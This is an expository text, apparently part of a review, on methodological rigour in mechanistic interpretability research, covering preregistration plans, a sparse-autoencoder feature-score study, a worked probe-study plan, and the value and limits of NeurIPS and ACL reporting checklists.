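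Vaccaro argues that the risk is greatest where researchers have many defensible choices and can easily rerun the experiment. Experiments with human participants allow many choices but are expensive to repeat, while standard benchmarks are easy to rerun but leave less room for choice. Much interpretability research on small models allows many choices and is easy to rerun, so it falls in the same high-risk group as experiments on agents.

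Researchers use the template to record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and a rule for handling refusals. They also describe their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried before choosing the final ones. Trying 15 prompts is a normal part of designing an experiment, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

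### An SAE study with planned and later analyses

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used such a separation in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a preprint from October. They asked whether the scores researchers use to find SAE features also predict the effects of intervening on those features. The study covered four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks, such as naming the language people speak in a country. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755, after removing ten that appeared in both sets.

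The scores predicted the effects of interventions poorly. When features were picked for their large coefficients in a simple linear probe, those coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the actual effect of a small steering step. An estimate from the network's gradients was almost exactly right for the same small steps. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient estimate got the direction of the effect right 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe did worse than chance partly because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, and the study counts a prediction of zero as wrong.

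They list which analyses they specified before computing the outcome and which they designed after seeing the overall results. The steering and single-feature ablation results above were planned, as were three predictions about ablating several features at once, each with a stated criterion. Two of these predictions held in all four models. The third was that interactions between features would account for most of what the gradient estimate missed. It had to hold in at least three models but held in only one. Without a plan, researchers could easily omit a failed prediction like this or present it as an interesting difference between models.

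The list also helps a reader weigh the successes. A main result in the abstract is that features selected by the gradient estimate have larger effects when ablated together than features selected by several common scores. Guo and colleagues designed this analysis after they knew the overall results but before running it, which they state in the main text but not in the abstract. They also disclose that they chose the opening example afterwards, using a rule that required a difference in favour of their method, and that only one case qualified. In that example, ablating the top-ranked feature for "In Turkey, people commonly speak" barely changes the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raises it from 0.349 to 0.403.

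They release the analysis specifications with the code. Unless a third party also holds a dated copy, readers have to take their word for the order of events, which is weaker protection than the public timestamp on Mahale's circuit study. Still, the list takes almost no effort to write, and most interpretability papers could include one.

### A worked plan for a probe study

The following plan is invented, but a researcher could use it as it stands. It again uses sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", to test whether a trained network carries the subject's number (singular or plural) forward to "cabinet", the last word before the verb.

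| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At the last word before the verb, a linear probe reads the subject's number more accurately from the trained network than from networks with random layers |
| Model version | Pythia-160m, final checkpoint, identified by a fingerprint of the weights file |
| Development data | 2,000 template sentences: 1,600 to train the probes, 400 to choose a layer |
| Sealed test data | 1,000 sentences whose nouns do not appear in the development data, held by a colleague |
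| Rule for choosing the layer | highest accuracy on the 400 sentences; in a tie, the earlier layer |
| Comparison network | 99 networks with random layers and the trained embeddings, each put through the same layer rule |
| Primary metric | accuracy on the test sentences, minus the average accuracy of the 99 random networks |
| Success threshold | a lead of at least 10 percentage points, and a higher accuracy than at least 95 of the 99 |
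| Exclusions | sentences with a noun that the model splits into several tokens, replaced before anyone computes activations |
| Deviation log | date, change, reason, and whether anyone had seen the test results |

**Claim and data.** The claim is deliberately limited to what a probe can read. The templates use all four combinations of singular and plural subjects and second nouns equally often, so the second noun's number doesn't predict the subject's. If every plural subject came with a singular second noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet", the probe could detect that "cabinet" is singular and predict a plural subject.

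The plan can give a rule for choosing a layer instead of naming one. Probes trained on the random networks may well exceed 50% accuracy, since even random layers mix some information about "keys" into the activations at "cabinet".

**Threshold.** If the trained network beats at least 95 of the 99 random ones, the test described earlier gives a p-value of at most (1 + 4)/100, or 0.05. The 10-point lead is a judgement about what would be worth reporting. Another researcher might choose 5 or 20, but either of them should choose before seeing the result.

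The sample should be large enough to distinguish leads well above the 10-point threshold from leads well below it. An accuracy measured on 1,000 independent sentences has a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. If the errors in the two accuracies are unrelated, their difference has a standard error of at most 2.2 points. A true lead of 15 points would pass about 99% of the time, and a true lead of 5 points about 1%. A true lead of exactly 10 points would pass about half the time, so a near miss should count as inconclusive.

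**Exclusions and deviations.** Nobody may drop a sentence because the probe got it wrong. If a problem turns up while the test data are still sealed, the researcher changes the plan and logs the change. If it turns up later, she reports the result with and without the change. Before registering, she should run the whole analysis on the development data, which will reveal decisions she had not noticed, like those in the Dutch trial. She can then register the code itself. Rubin mentions a similar proposal from Lakens and DeBruine, in which the registered code analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically. This is much easier in interpretability than in most sciences because the whole experiment is already code.

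Several analyses have to remain exploratory. The researcher will want to see how accuracy changes from layer to layer, which sentences the probe gets wrong, and whether some attention head seems to carry the information. She might also find an SAE feature that tracks the subject. All of this belongs in the paper, labelled as exploratory. To claim that the network needs the head or the feature, she would need a second plan, with an ablation and new sentences.

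### What the plan would cost

The figures here are rough estimates. Writing the plan and testing the code on development data might take two extra working days, and preparing the sealed test set and keeping the log might take one more. Those three days would add about 10% to a six-week project of 30 working days. A second study would probably need less extra time, since researchers could reuse most of the plan.

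A model this small needs little computing. Each of the 100 networks, including the trained one, has to process 3,000 sentences. At 300 sentences a second, all 300,000 take about 17 minutes. Fitting 1,200 probes, one for each layer of each network, might take 100 minutes at five seconds each. Nearly all of this time goes to the comparison networks, which a careful study would need with or without a plan. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 50 times as many, processing the sentences could take 14 hours or more. By comparison, Guo and colleagues needed at most about two GPU-hours per model for each of their analyses.

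The extra data take almost no work to produce if templates generate them. Checking 1,000 newspaper sentences by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take more than eight hours. A plan for steering or circuit discovery would probably take longer to write than one for a probe, because it has more settings to fix in advance.

### When anyone can inspect the model first

A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting anyone can't have seen the data. But the weights of Pythia-160m have been public for years, so a researcher could run a whole study on the model, then register the plan and publish the result as a confirmed prediction. The timestamp would show when the plan was registered, but not whether the study had already been run.

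Sealed test sentences solve part of the problem. The colleague can publish a fingerprint of the test file, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file, and release the sentences only after the researcher has registered the plan. A real result from Monday would then hold up on the new sentences, whereas a lucky one would probably disappear. Her having expected the real result would not make it less true of this model.

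Readers cannot tell from the seal what else she tried. Suppose she tested 20 grammatical properties in private, found that the trained network had a large lead on two of them, and registered a plan for one. The test would succeed and the specific claim would be correct, but readers might conclude that the network carries grammatical information forward in general, when 18 of the 20 attempts had failed. Vaccaro's field for pilot history addresses this problem, but it depends on the researcher's honesty, as does the question in Hofman and colleagues' form about earlier access to the test data. One of their students suggested automatically logging everything done during data preparation and training. Such logs would be harder to fake, though a researcher could still run her searches where they aren't logged.

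A better safeguard is to test the claim on a network that she has not been able to study, such as a new training run of the same design or a model due for release after the registration date. This would also test whether the finding holds for more than one network. Where nobody can afford another training run, a preregistration of work on a public model is best read as a commitment to an analysis, and as little evidence of what she did before registering.

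### Practical tasks instead of plans

Some interpretability researchers would rather put the effort of preregistration into testing whether methods are useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a task with a measurable outcome and judge a method by how much it helps compared with simpler ones. On this view, detecting harmful requests better than the alternatives on unseen data is evidence that a method is useful, whatever its inventors planned, and preregistration doesn't make up for failing such a test.

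This view has considerable merit. Hofman and colleagues themselves warn that a plan does not fix a metric that is a poor proxy for real-world success. Practical tests have also exposed failures that no plan would have caught. The coset explanation of group multiplication looked well supported until another team tried to use it to guarantee a network's accuracy. Guo and colleagues similarly judged scores for finding features by how well the scores predicted interventions on new prompts.

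However, a practical task leaves many of the same choices open. Researchers still have to pick the task, the metric and the baselines, and the social media example shows how much the metric alone can change the result. They may also tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. A held-out test set becomes less reliable if they keep reusing it, as three of the six students were inclined to do. Specifying these decisions in advance takes a page or less, and Hofman and colleagues expect the benefit to be greatest where truly new data are hard to get. Where a system is in daily use and new data keep arriving, overfitting to the test set will probably become apparent anyway.

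For a claim that a tool is useful, a fair test on unseen data with a strong baseline is better evidence than any registered plan. But many interpretability papers make claims about how a network works, which success on a task doesn't establish. As the probe on the random BERT showed, accuracy on new reviews is no evidence that a network computes sentiment. Often no practical task can distinguish the right explanation from a wrong one that predicts equally well. The researcher then has to design an experiment that can, and it is worth writing down beforehand which result would count against her explanation.

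## Reporting checklists at machine learning conferences

Few interpretability researchers preregister their studies, but many fill in a reporting checklist, because the large conferences where they publish require one. These checklists cover machine learning as a whole. Their value to interpretability depends on how much readers can learn from them about choices such as which layer, token position and features to study.

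### The two main checklists

NeurIPS first used a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and in 2020 it also asked authors to write about the broader impact of their work. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the programme chairs that year, announced a new checklist in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. NeurIPS (2021) described it as a way to consolidate the effort begun with the broader-impact sections.

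The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Eight cover the research itself, including its claims, limitations, reproducibility, code and statistics, and the other eight cover topics such as ethics, licences and human participants. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them, and publishes the final answers with accepted papers.

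Two checklist questions are most relevant to the choices researchers make in an interpretability study. One is whether the paper specifies "all the training and test details" that readers need to understand the results, including hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and how the authors chose them. The other is whether the error bars are "suitably and correctly defined" or the paper gives equivalent information about statistical significance.

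According to the template that authors fill in, reviewers will use the answers as one factor in their evaluation. Under the looser wording of the NeurIPS handbook (2026), reviewers may use the checklist as a tool. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection if the authors justify it, but according to the template, reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably on the questions about claims and reproducibility.

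The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has a similar checklist for natural language processing (NLP). It began at the 2022 conference of the association's North American chapter (NAACL), where *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* made it a condition for a paper to appear. ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, now collects the answers in its submission form. The questions are largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two earlier NLP checklists. Here too, a "no" with a justification is not grounds for rejection, but papers that systematically omit justifications or references to the relevant sections are rejected without review.

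Since EMNLP 2025, Association for Computational Linguistics conferences have published authors' answers to the Responsible NLP checklist as appendices to accepted papers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). The organisers hope that authors will take more care when others can read their answers. Misleading answers can also lead to rejection without review.

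The ACL guidance goes further than the NeurIPS guidance on unreported experiments. Authors should report the results of hyperparameter searches even if they stopped a search early or it didn't produce their best result. They should give the computing budget for all their experiments, not only the final runs, and state whether a number is a maximum, an average or a single run. A researcher who followed this advice for every choice of layer and feature would disclose much of what a multiverse analysis shows. But the guidance mostly concerns training models and measuring their performance, so someone who tried four layers in an ablation study may not think of the layer as a hyperparameter.

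### Whether checklists change what authors report

Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, reviewed the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, which combined the first checklist with a policy that encouraged authors to submit code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% the year before to nearly 75%. It is unclear how much the checklist contributed to this rise, because it was introduced alongside the code policy and there was no control group. Only 34% of reviewers said that the checklist answers helped them to evaluate a paper. Authors marked error bars as not applicable in 36% of submissions.

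Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 sets of answers to a predecessor of the ACL checklist. They found evidence that authors reported more about hyperparameters, summary statistics, validation performance and efficiency after the checklist's introduction. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Authors claimed to release code for only 46% of submissions, but reviewers rated those submissions 8% higher for reproducibility than the rest. Authors answered the checklist themselves, and careful authors may both answer "yes" more often and write better papers, so these correlations are weak evidence that the checklist improved anything.

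Conferences have also tried to improve authors' checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model commented on answers to the NeurIPS 2024 checklist. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and over 70% of respondents to a later survey found the comments useful. Inaccuracy was the most common complaint. The experimenters could also raise the model's ratings by giving it made-up justifications, which suggests that the ratings depended partly on how convincing an answer sounded.

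The best evidence on the effects of checklists comes from a randomised trial in animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. Authors in one group had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, while those in the other followed the journal's usual procedure. The journal accepted 762 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors checked these against 108 items without knowing which group each came from.

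No paper in either group complied fully. Reporting clearly improved on only one item, how the animals were kept, where the share of papers describing it rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. This is discouraging for checklists that authors fill in without anyone checking their answers.

The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) studied a checklist that the Nature journals introduced in 2013 and that their editors enforced. The share of animal research papers that reported all four of the main safeguards against bias, such as randomisation and blinding, rose from zero to 16.4%, while comparable papers from other publishers showed no such change. The journals were not randomised, but the contrast with the ARRIVE trial suggests that checklists improve reporting more when editors check the answers.

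All of these studies measured what authors disclosed or how reviewers rated it, not whether the papers' conclusions were more often correct. Disclosure can help with correctness indirectly, because readers who know how a researcher got a result can discount it. If she reports running hundreds of tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, readers will know to expect some significant results by chance. But disclosure doesn't make her finding more likely to be true, and it helps only readers who notice it.

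### Three interpretability papers and their answers

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token, using nine training seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads emerged at similar points in training across seeds, but their position in the network varied more. In a footnote, Trott reports results from an alternative metric that compares a head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current one. The timing results were qualitatively the same but the position results were not, so one of the paper's two main comparisons depends on the choice of metric.

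Readers learn about the metric only because Trott chose to mention it, not because the checklist prompted the disclosure. Trott answered the question on experimental settings with "not applicable" because the study involved no model training. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, that answer means that a paper has no experiments, so it was technically wrong. But the question is about training and test details, so Trott's interpretation is natural, and other interpretability researchers who analyse existing networks might well answer the same way.

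Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a sparse autoencoder whose features can have several dimensions, so that a single feature could represent all twelve months arranged in a ring. They write in their checklist that the experimental settings are detailed in the appendix and, under statistical significance, that they ran three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

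Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) answered the ACL checklist for *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* in much the same way, referring readers to one section and an appendix for the hyperparameter search and to three figures for the error bars. ACL 2026 used only part of the full checklist. The published form has no question about the total computing budget, which is the item where the guidance covers experiments beyond the final runs.

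None of these three sets of answers mentions a layer, a token position, a rule for selecting features, the number of specifications tried or how the authors picked their examples. The papers themselves may still give these details. For example, Dalili and Mahdavi state under their first figure that the activations come from layer 8 of Mistral-7B and that they selected the features for their responses to the names of months. But the checklist has no question about whether they tried other layers, so a reviewer who relied on it would not know.

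### Answering truthfully and leaving out the search

The agreement study shows how much an author can omit without lying. Suppose the researcher tries four layers, two token positions, three ablation methods, two rules for selecting the feature and two metrics, for a total of 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 specifications. Ablating the feature has a convincing effect in six of them. She writes a paper about the best of the six and completes the NeurIPS checklist.

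| Question | Truthful answer | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Yes, the abstract limits the claim to this model and task | The effect is convincing in only 6 of 96 specifications |
| Reproducibility | Yes, the paper gives the layer, position, feature and ablation method | Which alternatives she tried |
| Experimental settings | Yes, pilot experiments determined the settings | How many pilots she ran and what they found |
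| Statistical significance | Yes, error bars show the standard error over 500 sentences | How much the effect varies across specifications |
| Computing resources | Yes, the reported run took five minutes and the pilots about eight hours | The results of the pilots |

The last answer is the most revealing because the NeurIPS guidelines ask authors to disclose whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, including failed ones. A reader could divide eight hours by five minutes and guess that there were about 95 other runs, but would not know what they showed. The checklist also does not cover how she picked the sentences in her figures.

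The guidance on limitations encourages authors to discuss how robust their results are, so a conscientious researcher would probably mention the other specifications there. But she can truthfully answer "yes" even if she discusses only the small model and the single task.

Anyone who repeated her experiment would get the same result, because the paper describes the successful specification exactly. The checklist works well for this kind of reproducibility. Conferences could reduce the problem by adding a question about how many layers, positions, features and metrics the authors tried and what the unreported ones showed. She would then have to report the 90 failures or make a false statement, the choice Simmons and colleagues wanted to force on authors in psychology.

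### Proposals for interpretability

Interpretability researchers have proposed several more specific standards, including van der Ben and colleagues' five fields for feature scores, Lin and Liu's disclosures about causal assumptions, and Lan and colleagues' evolving guidelines. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a broader framework and complain that papers often show carefully selected examples, omit failures and lack adequate baselines.

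The protocol has five steps. Researchers first define the model, layers, behaviour and criteria for success. They then choose baselines, apply the method with different seeds and settings, measure five properties, and report all five, along with any failures. The properties are whether a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the findings are, whether the identified components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation.

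One of the stability measures applies directly to researcher degrees of freedom:

sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

Here each result comes from a different combination of settings. If ablating a feature lowers the probability of "are" by 8, 10 and 12 percentage points under three combinations, the sensitivity is 4/10, or 0.4.

This measure makes a finding look more fragile when a researcher tries more settings, because the gap between the highest and lowest results grows with the number of settings. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2. With two independent settings, the expected gap is 1.13 standard deviations and the sensitivity is about 0.23. With 12, the expected gap is 3.26 standard deviations and the sensitivity is about 0.65. Reporting the standard deviation and the number of settings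 would avoid most of this problem.

A low sensitivity can also mislead if the researcher calculates it from averages. The average detection scores that van der Ben and colleagues found on Apertus have a sensitivity of only about 0.008 across random draws, although the list of the ten best features changed almost completely.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which intervening on a component has an effect of at least τ, a threshold the researcher chooses:

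coverage = share of inputs with |effect| ≥ τ

If ablation lowers the probability of "are" by 2, 4, 6, 12 and 30 points on five sentences, coverage is 60% with a threshold of 5 points and 40% with a threshold of 10. The choice of threshold is therefore another researcher degree of freedom. Because the formula uses the absolute change, a sentence on which ablation raised the probability by 12 points would also count. Reporting coverage would still do a lot to discourage cherry-picking, since three striking examples look much less impressive when coverage is 5%.

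Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones, that thresholds may be arbitrary, and that measuring all five properties could be too expensive in large studies. Human evaluation is particularly slow and costly. Their suggested baselines include random directions, individual neurons and supervised probes, but not a network with random weights, the comparison that revealed the problem with the sentiment probe on the random BERT.

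Mechanistic Validity is a website that grades claims by the strength of their evidence, on a scale of five progressive tiers. Its author is unclear, as the page on the lowest tier lists none. According to that page, *Verdict Tier 1*, a claim is "proposed" if it has a defined concept, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement. To reach the second tier, "causally suggestive", it needs at least one well-controlled ablation or patching experiment showing that the mechanism is necessary, with random components for comparison.

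The website's example is a claim that an SAE feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small represents nouns. The feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a probe for nouns, and nouns appear in the relevant place in 18 of the 20 texts that activate the feature most. The verdict is "proposed", because nobody has intervened on the feature or ruled out that it tracks word frequency. Authors must report the concept, the measuring instrument, a result with its uncertainty, and the experiment that would move the claim up a tier.

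This would help readers tell a correlation from a demonstrated cause, and it takes an author very little time. But the minimum report omits how many features or layers the researcher examined. The count of 18 out of 20 also comes from the strongest examples. A feature that responded only to the word "papers" could score 20 out of 20 and miss every other noun, which a measure like coverage would reveal.

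In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out principles rather than a checklist. They argue that interpretability could help evaluate models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted test could refute. A predictive claim helps researchers anticipate which inputs will cause a model to fail.

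Lee and colleagues use "reproducible" in a stricter sense than the NeurIPS checklist does. Under the checklist, readers must have what they need to repeat the experiment. Lee and colleagues also want the interpretation to hold across runs and on unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a translation model with a neuron that appears to detect doctors and leads to masculine words in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could equally be detecting men. Another team could repeat the experiment on similar sentences and draw the same wrong conclusion. To find out which interpretation is right, researchers need sentences that separate the two ideas, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

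The principles are sensible but hard for a reviewer to apply, since almost any author can claim to meet them. The first principle would be easier to check if authors were asked which result would have counted against their explanation. The proposals are also less independent than they may appear, because some share authors. Fazl Barez co-wrote both the review and the paper by Lee and colleagues. Lan and Oozeer, who lead the proposal for evolving guidelines, also co-wrote the review.

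### A precedent in brain imaging

The Organization for Human Brain Mapping's Committee on Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing (COBIDAS) has written detailed guidelines for brain-imaging research. *Best practices in data analysis and sharing in neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2017) presents its recommendations in seven areas, from experimental design and preprocessing to data sharing. One item calls for a complete list of the effects that researchers tested and those they left out, which is close to the question missing from the NeurIPS checklist.

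Little is known about compliance with the guidelines. Before they were published, Carp (2012) reviewed 241 functional MRI papers in *The secret lives of experiments* and found that many omitted important details of their methods. Nobody seems to have done a comparable survey afterwards. Volunteers have since worked on a web version of the checklist, partly because the original tables are long and awkward to use.

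The COBIDAS guidelines proved useful in a study that gave 70 teams the same brain scans and required them to describe their analyses according to the guidelines. The teams still disagreed, but their descriptions helped Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues investigate why. For example, teams with smoother statistical maps were more likely to report significant results. Interpretability researchers could use similarly detailed descriptions to find out which analysis choices change the circuits or features they find.

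### What checklists cost

As an illustration, if authors spend five minutes on each of the 16 questions in the NeurIPS checklist, it takes 80 minutes per paper, or about 27,000 hours for 20,000 submissions. At the same rate, one more question for 500 interpretability papers would add about 42 hours. The harder part of answering is remembering what the project tried. A researcher who runs her specifications from a script can log them automatically, but one who browses features by hand would have to keep notes.

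Reviewers' time is scarcer than authors' time. The ARRIVE trial also suggests that authors take the questions seriously only if reviewers pay attention to the answers. If 500 papers each had four reviewers, and each reviewer spent two minutes per paper checking the answers, the checks would take about 67 hours in total. Reviewers would learn little from an answer such as "the details are in the appendix", so a useful question should require a number or a short table. Authors will still be tempted to tick boxes, and a reviewer may trust a paper too much because the form is complete.

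Conferences also risk fixing standards too early. Brain-imaging researchers wrote the COBIDAS guidelines about 25 years after functional MRI began, when most studies followed a familiar series of steps. Interpretability methods are changing much faster. If a conference had required every SAE paper to report spurious correlation removal with 500 features ablated, authors would have had a reason to optimise a score that Chanin later found tends to rank better SAEs lower. Conferences can reduce this risk by asking authors what they tried and letting them choose the metric. They can also revise the questions, as ACL Rolling Review did in 2024, when methods change or the answers turn out uninformative.
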